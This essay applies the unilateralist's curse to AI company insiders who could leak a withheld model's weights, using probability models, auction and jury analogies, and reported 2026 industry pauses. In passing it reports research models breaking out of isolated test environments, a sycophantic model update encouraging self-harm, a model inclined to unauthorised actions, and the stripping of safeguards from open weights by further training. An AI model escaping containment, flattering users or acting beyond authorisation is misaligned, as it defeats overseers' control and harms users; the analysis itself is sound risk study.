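# The unilateralist's curse and AI staff who could release a withheld model

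## Withheld models and the people who could release them

The unilateralist's curse arises when several well-meaning people can each take the same action without the others' consent. If each of them acts whenever they judge the action to be good, it happens more often than it should, because one person who overestimates its value is enough to make it happen. In an AI company, the action can be releasing a model that the company has decided to withhold. Some staff need access to the company's models to do their jobs, and any of them who can copy a model could release it, whatever the leadership and the rest of the staff thought.

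### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that calculates with them. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights until the model does its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or permission.

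Companies usually keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers. Customers send text and get text back, and the company can filter both, ban accounts, or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI releases to show how much of this control depends on keeping the weights private. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but existing copies would have kept working.

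Releasing a model's weights also lets people remove its safeguards. Filters are separate from the model, so anyone running a private copy can leave them out. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but further training can undo it. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of published text models that people have altered for this purpose, and they accept that enough further training will defeat any model's safeguards. Nobody can monitor how all the copies are used. This is a problem if the developer withheld the model because its safeguards were not ready.

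Publishing weights also has benefits, and a conscientious insider might well have them in mind. Independent researchers could do safety research on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier of its day, because they had its weights. Publishing weights also spreads control of the technology beyond a few firms.

A pause is a deliberate decision to stop or delay training or releasing models. Unlike publishing a model, it can be reversed. The company can end the pause at any time, extend it, or lift it in parts, and someone who has held off releasing a model can still change their mind. A pause can also cause losses, some of them permanent. Patients may wait longer for a drug that the model would have helped to find, or a rival may pull ahead. But these losses build up while the pause lasts, so the people responsible can look at them and reconsider.

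### The pauses of 2026

The leading companies now routinely hold models back. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first big phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had forced the decision. According to the relevant passage, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the two main reasons were to improve the security around the weights and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

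Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, as of December 3, the plan was still in place and the models Anthropic already sells remained available.

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. In July 2026, one of its research models broke out of its isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Immediately afterward, OpenAI stopped some uses of its frontier models in research, then let each part of that work resume once it met the new security rules. OpenAI's August 18 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training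 by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold.

OpenAI paused work more broadly in the autumn, after a model in training reached an outside chatbot on September 20 from an environment that the company had meant to cut off from the internet. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and staff halted the job about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, describes the episode, and a Japanese outlet reported the document's contents in detail (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)).

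During that stop OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been about to release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against a tendency to do things nobody had authorised.

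The model from Anthropic's delayed pretraining run does not exist yet, so an insider has no weights to publish. GPT-6.1 Astra had already been trained when OpenAI announced its delay. That made it a withheld model, meaning a trained model that its developer has decided not to release, either for now or permanently. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Mills, people inside the companies are debating whether to keep future models internal permanently, and many of them doubt that such powerful models can be released safely.

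Companies are withholding models with both beneficial and dangerous abilities. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a major open problem since the nineteenth century, while working with an unreleased version of Claude. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was also internal, and OpenAI had no plans to release it. A well-meaning person could want everyone to have the first model's abilities and still fear the release of the second, but there is no reason to expect that the two kinds of ability will always come in separate models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, since the company's own use of it carries risks.

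Informed people also disagree about how much a pause achieves. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this is slightly too low, according to Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The estimate covers the training delay but not the hold on releases. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. One commenter under StanislavKrym's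 post wondered whether the delay was a real pause or just the ordinary gap between two phases of work.

Outsiders interpreted one six-week delay in many different ways, so people with access to a withheld model would probably also disagree about whether it should be withheld. That disagreement is enough to produce the unilateralist's curse.

### The curse in words

In a hypothetical case, five colleagues at an AI company look after the systems that store a withheld model. The model is very good at designing drugs and nearly as good at finding weaknesses in other people's software, and the company is withholding it until it can block the second use. All five want what is best for the world, and each has thought the matter over privately. Four conclude that the company is right to withhold the model, though one of them only narrowly. The fifth, Ines, thinks a competitor will publish something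 comparable within months anyway, so withholding the model protects nobody and deprives the sick of half a year of research. She publishes the weights, so the model is released even though four of the five wanted it withheld.

Ines is neither greedy nor reckless, and she may be as good a judge as the others. Each of the five made an estimate from incomplete evidence, and such estimates scatter around the truth, some too high and some too low. If one colleague had been far too pessimistic about release, that person would simply have left the model alone, as the others did. An error in the optimistic direction, however, can lead to release. The outcome therefore depends on the most favourable estimate in the group, even if the average is sensible. If ten people had access instead of five, the most favourable estimate would probably be further above the truth.

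None of this proves that Ines was wrong. She may have been the only one who saw the situation clearly, in which case it was lucky that she could act. But when anyone in a group can release a model on their own judgment, and many such cases come up, the group will release models that it would have been better to withhold.

Three philosophers, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), named and analysed the effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which also gives a short formula for it. Their opening example is close to the case of Ines. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus and must decide whether to publish. Publication could help both people who want to build defences and people who want a weapon. Most of the group think it too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The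 paper also describes real cases, including the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting a few rabbits to do little harm, and they went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of the action does not depend on who takes it. This holds well enough among insiders, since the weights are the same whichever colleague publishes them, but it fails between an insider and the company. A company that changed its mind would most likely offer the model from its own servers, with filters, perhaps to a few customers at first, and could withdraw it later. An insider can release only the bare weights. An employee who is quite sure that the company ought to release a model therefore still needs a separate argument for an unauthorised release,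 which is a different and more dangerous act.

The curse also applies to reversible actions, but in a milder form, in which people waste effort undoing one another's mistakes and may end up in a tug-of-war. Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, so the first person to release them settles the matter.

### Which insiders, and which disclosures

"Insider" here means a person whose job gives them the practical ability to copy or publish the weights, and who would do so only for the common good. Companies also have to guard against people who steal secrets for money, out of spite or for a foreign state, but that problem needs different remedies, because a spy will not be moved by the thought that others with access judged the matter differently. Real motives are often mixed, and someone with a grudge against an employer can sincerely believe that the world needs the model. But self-interest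 does not cause the curse, which would arise even in a company that hired only honest and public-spirited people.

Publishing weights also differs from reporting wrongdoing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected that if Anthropic had announced its delay and then quietly carried on, somebody inside would have blown the whistle. That person would have handed over information that a regulator or journalist could check, the company could answer, and others could correct if it was mistaken, but nobody could use it to run the model. Some reporting can even go through official channels. 日本時事新聞 reports that under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group decides when staff disagree.

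An insider who publishes a model's weights gives everyone a capability at once. Some information is itself a capability, so the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. In the HIV example, a good enough description of the virus might be all that a skilled laboratory needs. A detailed account of how a company trains its models would fall near the line, while the weights themselves are clearly a capability.

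## Why the most convinced insider decides

In the hypothetical case, Ines overruled four colleagues just by acting. Bostrom and colleagues use a probability model to work out how often to expect this. In the model, V is the true value to the common good of publishing the weights rather than leaving them on the company's servers. If V is negative, the release does more harm than good. None of the N insiders knows V. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus an error, and the errors are independent, so one person's error gives no information about anyone else's. Each insider follows the naive rule of releasing the weights whenever their own estimate is above zero.

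Suppose V is −2. An insider will want to release the model only if their error is greater than +2, because any smaller error leaves the estimate below zero. For a harmful release in general, the error has to be greater than −V. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no greater than x. One insider then leaves the model alone with probability F(−V). Since the errors are independent, the chance that all N insiders leave it alone is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one of them releases it is therefore

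1 − F(−V)^N.

If F(−V) is even slightly below 1, F(−V)^N approaches zero as N grows, so the chance of a wrongful release approaches certainty. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes an exception. If errors have an upper limit, and the release is so bad that even the largest possible error could not make it look good, nobody goes ahead.

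The earlier version also explains why mistakes in the two directions do not cancel out. A good release fails to happen only if every insider underestimates it. With five insiders, a release with V = +1 fails to happen in about one in 10,000 cases, while a release with V = −1 happens in 58% of cases.

The table applies the formula to harmful releases. V is in standard deviations of the errors, and one standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical mistake. The errors follow a bell curve, as in the paper's examples. The figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured V or the errors for a real model.

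| True value of the release | 1 insider | 5 insiders | 50 insiders | 200 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = −1 | 16% | 58% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| V = −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 68% | 99% |
| V = −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.5% | 24% |

At V = −2, a single insider would make the wrong decision about once in 44 cases, so these people are good judges. Even so, someone in a group of 50 would probably release the model, and someone in a group of 200 almost certainly would. Bostrom and colleagues write that at V = −1 the chance of release passes 50% with four people. It is actually 49.9% for four and 58% for five, but this doesn't affect their argument.

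The number of insiders matters most when the harm is moderate. With five insiders, a release has an even chance of happening when V is about −1.1. That value falls to −2.2 with 50 insiders and −2.7 with 200. Widening access therefore exposes a company to worse releases, though each additional person adds less risk than the one before. A sufficiently harmful release stays unlikely even in a large group, because almost nobody could mistake it for a good one.

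### Auctions and juries

Economists knew a commercial version of this problem long before anyone applied it to altruists. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces it to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote in 1971 about auctions of drilling rights. A piece of seabed contains the same oil whoever drills it, but each company has to rely on its own experts' estimate. The company with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most, win, and then find less oil than it expected. According to an extract from a newer edition of Thaler's book (Fortune, 2025), the auctions a company wins are not a random sample of the auctions it enters. The people who release a model are likewise not a random sample of the people who considered it.

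Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Every jar was worth $8. Across 48 auctions, the students' average estimate was $5.13 and the average winning bid was $10.01. The winners lost about $2 on average, even though the group's average estimate was much too low. A workforce that is generally too wary of releasing models could produce a reckless release in the same way.

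Evidence from real oil leases is less clear. One study that Thaler cites covered 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Another study of the same sales made different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, and found that the companies made money. Even on those assumptions, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids. So at least some experienced firms, with large sums at stake, seem to have overestimated what they were buying.

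The oil companies lost their own money when they bid too high, and they could look back over hundreds of leases to see whether they were doing so. But an insider who publishes a model's weights does so only once, and most of the harm falls on other people.

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) seems to contradict this, because it implies that larger groups make better decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. Suppose people vote independently on a question with one right answer, and all are equally reliable and more likely to be right than wrong. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

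The insiders in the table meet these conditions. At V = −1, each of them judges the release correctly 84% of the time. If five of them voted, a majority would favour the release in about 3% of cases. If they each followed the naive rule instead, with the same estimates, somebody would release the model in 58% of cases. As more people are added, the chance of a majority for release falls towards zero, and the chance that somebody releases the model rises towards 100%.

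The difference arises because release depends on the highest estimate of its value. Condorcet's theorem is about majorities, but averages behave similarly. As a group grows, errors in opposite directions cancel out and the average settles near the truth, while the highest estimate moves further from it. If errors follow a bell curve, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.2 standard deviations too high, and the highest of 200 is 2.7 too high. A company with a large staff whose collective judgment was excellent could therefore still have its weights released by the one person who most overestimated the value of releasing them.

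### Fear, unequal judgment and shared mistakes

The most obvious difference between real insiders and those in the formula is that real insiders have something to lose. Someone who publishes a company's weights can expect to be fired and may face prosecution. Suppose these risks make insiders act only when their estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. At V = −2, an insider would then act only if their error were greater than 3, so the chances in the V = −2 row of the table would fall to those in the V = −3 row. With 200 insiders, the chance of a release would drop from 99% to 24%.

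Punishment therefore helps a good deal, but it doesn't deter the most convinced insiders. Without any fear of punishment, the insiders who would act at V = −2 believe on average that the release is worth about +0.4. Those who would still act despite the threat of punishment believe on average that it is worth about +1.3. They are further from the truth, and colleagues would probably find them harder to persuade. They may also be hard to deter, because someone who thinks that a pause is causing thousands of deaths could consider ending it well worth a prison sentence.

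A general tendency to underestimate the value of release has the same mathematical effect as a higher bar for releasing. In the 2013 version of the paper, Bostrom and colleagues accept that such pessimism could offset the curse in some groups, but the chance of a release still rises as more people gain access. They also concede that where other pressures strongly discouraged people from acting alone in the past, the curse may have brought the amount of independent action closer to the ideal. Whether fear inside an AI company discourages release too little or too much depends on the number of insiders and on how good or bad the typical withheld model would be for the world. Such fear also differs from deliberately raising your own bar to account for the number of other insiders.

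The formula also assumes that everyone judges equally well. Some people have less relevant knowledge or are more easily carried away by an argument, so their estimates scatter more widely, and only their optimistic mistakes affect the outcome. At V = −2, doubling one person's typical error raises their chance of acting from 2.3% to 16%. If the other four in a group of five are unchanged, the group's chance of a release rises from 11% to 23%, and the one erratic judge is more likely to release the model than the other four combined. Bazerman and Samuelson found the same tendency in their auctions, where the winner's curse grew with uncertainty about the object's value as well as with the number of bidders (*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, 1983).

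Independence is the least realistic assumption. Colleagues read the same test results, so a misleading safety test would mislead everyone who relied on it. They also use the same concepts and hear the same arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, such common causes make people's errors correlate even if they never discuss the question.

Shared errors weaken the curse, because 200 people who think alike provide fewer than 200 separate chances for an extreme estimate. If the correlation between any two insiders' errors is 0.5, the chance of a release at V = −2 falls from 11% to 8% for five insiders, from 68% to 30% for 50, and from 99% to 47% for 200. All three are still much higher than the 2.3% for one person acting alone. Shared errors also make a majority vote less protective, because a vote will not correct the staff if most of them have overestimated the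 value of a release for the same reason.

Insiders may disagree about values as well as facts, which is a deeper difficulty. Two people could agree on how many patients a model would help and how many cyberattacks it would enable, but disagree about whether to release it because they weigh present benefits against the risk of a catastrophe differently. The formula, like the jury theorem, requires that there be a right answer. If there is none, it makes little sense to say that Ines overestimated V. The person most in favour of release still decides for everyone, and people who reject that person's values have a reason to object even if nobody has made a mistake.

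### Futile or harmful?

Two beliefs seem especially likely to persuade a conscientious insider to end a pause: that it is futile, because somebody else will soon publish a model just as good, and that it does harm. The two often go together, as in Amodei's case against stopping or pausing AI development altogether. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei also cites the technology's great benefits and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

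According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic made the futility argument in a 2026 report. It argued that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims, so it favoured a joint pause by leading laboratories in several countries, with a way to check that all of them complied. This argument is about what a company should do, and it is harder for an insider to use it to justify publishing weights.

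Ines, who expected a competitor to catch up within months, counted six months of lost drug research but no prevented harm. If her company's pause delays the drug research by six months, it also delays attacks made with the same model by six months. If a competitor will publish next week, the pause prevents very little harm, but ending it early also gains very little.

A little algebra makes this clearer. Suppose an equally capable model will be freely available in T months. Let b be the good that such a model does in a month and h the harm. An early release adds T months of both, so its value is

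V = T × (b − h).

A smaller T makes V smaller but cannot turn it from negative to positive. Anyone who thinks V is positive must already think b is greater than h, and so must think the release would be worthwhile even if no competitor existed. Believing that withholding the model is futile lowers the stakes, which might make a nervous insider more willing to act, but it provides no reason to act.

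The formula is too simple because it treats every month alike. The harm may be worst at the beginning, before hospitals and software companies have had time to prepare. In that case, an early release brings the worst period forward to a time when defences are weaker, and the futility argument gives the insider even less reason to release the model. On the other hand, a drug discovered six months earlier may save people who would otherwise have died, but that benefit still has to outweigh the harm done in the same six months.

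An insider therefore needs a further premise, which could be that a pause helps less careful competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race between two developers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. A developer that believes its safeguards are better than its rival's is more willing to move first when it expects a catastrophe to be worse. The developers who worry most about disaster thus have the strongest incentive to race, even if their own safety work is inadequate.

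The paper describes this result as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. The curse arises from random errors among people who share an aim, and it makes no difference which of them acts. In the race, each developer acts because it thinks it matters a great deal who gets there first. That belief could give a careful company a reason to end its own pause, but it is a poor reason for an insider to publish the weights, because the less careful competitor can download them too.

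The worry that withholding models concentrates power is a better argument for an unauthorised release. If a company keeps its strongest model for its own use, a few executives may gain abilities that nobody else has, and publishing the weights would end that advantage directly. But this worry conflicts with the belief that withholding is futile, because if others will match the model in three months, the company's monopoly will last only that long. An insider could answer that three months with a much stronger model is enough to build a lasting lead. The insider may be right, but then competitors will not really catch up, and the insider can no longer claim that everyone will soon have the model's abilities anyway.

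### Why the estimates vary so much

Even the simplest quantity here, the time until others catch up, is hard to estimate. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares the scores of models with published weights against earlier scores of the best proprietary models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can handle. The estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is about six months, with the lag expected to stay there. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

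These figures differ partly because they measure different things. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years by a single set of benchmarks, since every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. The lag also varies by ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performs as well as closed models did six or seven months earlier. The model in the Ines case is dangerous because it finds weaknesses in software, so the cybersecurity lag would be more relevant to her than Raschka's 93 days. An insider who already wanted to release the model could easily settle on the 93-day figure because it is shorter.

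None of these lags applies directly to a withheld model. Researchers can compare only the models they can test, and a company's unreleased model may be well ahead of its public ones. An insider also knows little about what competitors are withholding, which may include an equally good model.

An unauthorised release would change the conditions on which people base their estimates of the danger. Astral Codex Ten argues that open-weight models would pose only a limited threat of AI takeover, even if the big companies had learned to control their own models. That argument depends on closed frontier models staying about six months ahead. An insider who published a frontier model would eliminate that lead in a day, so the argument for ordinary open-weight releases does not automatically apply to this one.

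V depends on the difference between the benefits and harms, which are harder to estimate than the lag. Suppose that a release would do 100 units of good and 110 of harm, so that V is −10. Suppose also that insiders' estimates have a standard deviation of 30 for the good and 40 for the harm, with independent errors. The standard deviation of the difference is then 50, five times the size of V. Each insider has a 42% chance of concluding that the release would be good, and the chance that at least one of five does so is 93%. The numbers are invented, but errors tend to be large relative to V whenever two large and uncertain quantities nearly balance.

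Better information would not necessarily make people agree. Lifland and Amodei both think the American lead over China is short, but they disagree about a general pause. Lifland argues that the short lead is a reason to seek an international agreement, because making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead would allow. Lifland would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Access to a company's confidential facts would probably not settle this kind of disagreement.

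### When one person can block a release

The same mathematics applies in reverse when one person can stop something that most people favour. Suppose a company releases a model only if the heads of five teams all approve, and each approves whenever their own estimate of V is above zero. The lowest estimate then decides the outcome. If the release would be good, with V = +2, there is an 11% chance that at least one head underestimates V badly enough to block it, the same as the chance of a wrongful release at V = −2. If the company required 50 approvals, the chance of blocking the release would rise to 68%.

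Bostrom and colleagues count these cases as part of the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. National interest explains some vetoes, but others may reflect honest disagreement about what would be best for everyone. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying the resolution would obstruct peace talks.

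One member can also decide the outcome when people want different things and nobody has made an error. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) considers a project that goes ahead only if every member of a group accepts it. The project's promoter has to persuade the member who values it least, because anything good enough for that person will also satisfy the rest.

A mistaken veto is usually easier to repair than a mistaken release. The company can ask the reluctant team head again next month, with new evidence, whereas nobody can recall published weights. But vetoes have drawbacks too, and a company can be prone to both mistaken vetoes and mistaken releases. Requiring more approvals doesn't restrain the people who can copy the weights, and it makes the company withhold models it ought to release more often. An insider who thinks the company has made a mistake will then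 more often be right.

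## Discounting one's own confident verdict

An insider who takes the curse seriously can respond by becoming harder to persuade. Bostrom and colleagues make this a rule, the principle of conformity, for anyone who wants to serve the common good and could start or block something alone. Such people should become less likely to act alone, by just enough that the curse would disappear if everyone in their position did the same.

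The principle doesn't specify how to do this, but Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways. People can deliberate together, sharing evidence and arguments to try to agree. Each person can privately adjust their belief by lowering a favourable estimate. Or people can keep their beliefs but leave the decision to a group, an institution or one chosen person. Deliberation is the obvious first step, but it takes time, the people with access may not know who the others are, and well-briefed people often still disagree at the end. Sometimes sharing the facts would itself be the disclosure in dispute. Adjusting a belief requires no meeting or vote, so Ines could do it alone.

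### The decisive case

If any of her four colleagues publishes the weights, the model is out whatever Ines does, so her choice matters only if all four hold back. She should therefore base her decision on what the release would be worth in that case. If four well-meaning people all hold back, each has probably concluded that the release would do harm. Ines should lower her own estimate to allow for this, even if she has never discussed the matter with them.

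The argument holds even if she is nearly certain that one of her colleagues will release the model, because the cases in which someone else releases it give her no reason to choose either way. If the model has been on the company's servers for months, she doesn't have to imagine the decisive case, in which all of them hold back, because they have had access all that time and none of them has published it.

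Sensible bidders reason the same way. At Bazerman and Samuelson's auctions, a careful student would have estimated what a jar of coins was worth if nobody else in the room would bid as much for it, and bid no more than that. Economists call this bid shading.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a person's estimate of an action's value should be before they act. They assume that the true value follows a bell curve centred on zero, so that before anyone sees the evidence the action is as likely to be good as bad. People's errors in estimating that value are independent and follow a bell curve of the same width. Everyone knows all of this and knows that the others use the same threshold. One person alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, only if it is at least 1.

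The figure for four people shows how the adjustment works. Someone whose evidence points to a value of +1 should estimate V at only about +0.5 even before considering the others, because the evidence is noisy and the average case is worth zero. In the case where this person's choice decides the outcome, the other three all have evidence pointing to less than +1. Accounting for that lowers the best estimate to zero. If the person's own evidence pointed to anything less than +1, the estimate would be negative.

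A threshold of 1 prevents many harmful releases, but also some good ones. If V is −1, four people will release the model about half the time under the naive rule, but only about 9% of the time with the threshold. If V is +1, they will almost always release it under the naive rule, but the threshold will prevent release in about 6% of cases. This threshold assumes that the average release is worth zero. If companies usually have good reasons for withholding models, the average release is harmful and the threshold should be higher.

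Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do these calculations. People only roughly approximate ideal reasoners, and the value of releasing a model does not come as a single number. But Ines can manage a cruder version. She can imagine learning that all four of her colleagues have studied the question carefully and decided against release, and ask herself whether she would still go ahead.

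### Fifteen insiders and a regress

A simpler example shows a problem with this reasoning. Fifteen insiders have access to a withheld model. Releasing it is equally likely to be good or bad, and each insider independently judges correctly three times in four. Wrongly releasing the model is exactly as bad as wrongly withholding it. Under the naive rule, each insider acts on their own judgment. If release would be bad, all fifteen hold back with probability 0.75^15, or 1.3%, so at least one of them releases the model 98.7% of the time.

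Now suppose one insider favours release and knows that the others follow the naive rule. Her choice matters only if none of the other fourteen releases the model, which means that all fourteen have judged release to be bad. Her judgment favours release by odds of 3 to 1, and each of theirs counts against it by the same odds. One of their judgments cancels hers, leaving thirteen, so the odds against release are 3^13 to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1, and she should hold back.

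But the others can work this out too. If they all conclude that they should hold back regardless of their own opinions, their inaction no longer reflects those opinions. The insider then learns nothing from it and has only her own judgment, which is right 75% of the time, so she should release the model. So should everyone else who favours release. This is the naive rule again, and the original reason for holding back applies once more.

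The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* resolves the regress with Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 result about juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror can change the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, much as an insider can change the outcome only if all the others hold back. The solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In it, insiders who oppose release always hold back, and those who favour it release the model only some of the time.

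Let a be the chance that an insider who favours release goes ahead. If the release would be bad, a quarter of insiders wrongly favour it, so each holds back with probability 1 − a/4. If it would be good, three quarters favour it, and each holds back with probability 1 − 3a/4. An insider will be willing to leave the matter to chance only if good and bad are equally likely in the decisive case. Her own favourable judgment is three times as likely if the release is good, so this requires

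3 × (1 − 3a/4)^14 = (1 − a/4)^14.

The solution is a = 0.145, so each insider who favours release should go ahead about 14.5% of the time. The table compares this with the naive rule and with the case where only one person has access.

| Who has access, and what they do | Bad model released | Good model not released | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 insiders, naive rule | 98.7% | almost never | 49% |
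| 15 insiders, discounting | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| 1 insider, own judgment | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Discounting cuts bad releases by more than half and stops the risk from growing towards certainty. With 200 insiders, each person who favoured release would go ahead only about 1% of the time, but the chance of a bad release would still be about 42%. The essay concludes that the curse in its original form affects people who follow the naive rule, and that much informal discussion omits this condition. With other assumptions about accuracy and stakes, the chance of a bad release in a large rational group can be close to zero or close to one.

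Even so, fifteen perfectly rational insiders do worse on average than one insider of the same ability. Together they have far more evidence, but they cannot combine it by guessing at one another's opinions. A majority vote would do much better, according to the essay.

The two mistakes are unlikely to be equally harmful when nobody can undo a release. If a bad release does twice as much harm as failing to release a good model, each insider who favours release should go ahead less than 6% of the time. The share of bad models released then falls to 19%, but the group fails to release 52% of good ones. If a bad release does at least three times as much harm, nobody should release the model on a judgment that is right three times in four. This applies even to an insider who is the only person with access, so at that level of harm irreversibility is reason enough not to release, regardless of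 the curse.

Few conscientious people would want to decide a model's release at random, as acting 14.5% of the time would require. Randomising is needed mainly because the example allows only two opinions, for and against. Real insiders have varying degrees of confidence, like the jurors analysed in Martinelli (1998), who perceive a full range of evidence. Insiders with graded evidence can use a threshold, as in Bostrom and colleagues' calculation, and act only when their evidence is unusually strong.

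Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that the best strategy that identical people can share without communicating is an equilibrium, but only a weak one if it involves chance. This means that a single person can change the odds on which they act without making the expected result any better or worse. If the other fourteen discount correctly, an insider who favours release could therefore publish every time, or never, instead of 14.5% of the time, and do equally well on average. But if all fifteen published every time they favoured release, they would be back at 98.7%.

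Armstrong adds that people might do better if they had different roles. In this example they would, because the average error would fall from 30% to 25% if fourteen insiders agreed never to act and the fifteenth followed her own judgment. But private discounting was supposed to make such an agreement unnecessary.

### What colleagues' inaction is worth as evidence

How much an insider should discount her own verdict depends on why her colleagues have held back. In the examples, they hold back because they think the release would be harmful, or because they are discounting too. Real employees may be afraid of prison, feel bound by their contracts, or never have thought about the question. Suppose fear means that colleagues who favour release would go ahead only one time in twenty. The fact that none of the fourteen has acted then lowers an insider's confidence only from 75% to 68%. If wrongly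 releasing the model and wrongly withholding it were equally bad, she would have good reason to release it.

An insider at an AI company could fairly raise this serious objection to reading much into colleagues' inaction. But the fifteen-insider example leaves out the people who decided to withhold the model. If they too are right three times in four and judged independently, their decision cancels her own favourable judgment. Their decision and the inaction of fourteen frightened colleagues together lower her confidence to 41%. She might reply that the leadership was protecting a commercial advantage, which would make its decision weaker evidence of harm. But she would need grounds for this other than her disagreement with the decision.

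In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument for discounting but thinks that many institutions already protect society from overconfident individuals. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks discounting matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Unlike the malaria drug, a model released without authorisation has no later stage of testing.

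Colleagues who can talk need to infer less from one another's inaction. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds limited communication to a model of strategic juries and finds general conditions under which jurors do best by voting sincerely. Insiders can likewise discuss whether a model should stay private without anyone proposing to publish it. If Ines knows what her colleagues think, it matters much less whether fear would have stopped them from acting. She then has to decide how much weight to give their opinions.

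### Agreement among rational people

A theorem in mathematical economics seems to imply that she and her colleagues should end up agreeing. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any evidence. Each then learns something and arrives at a new probability for some event. If these new probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because both people must know the two probabilities, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

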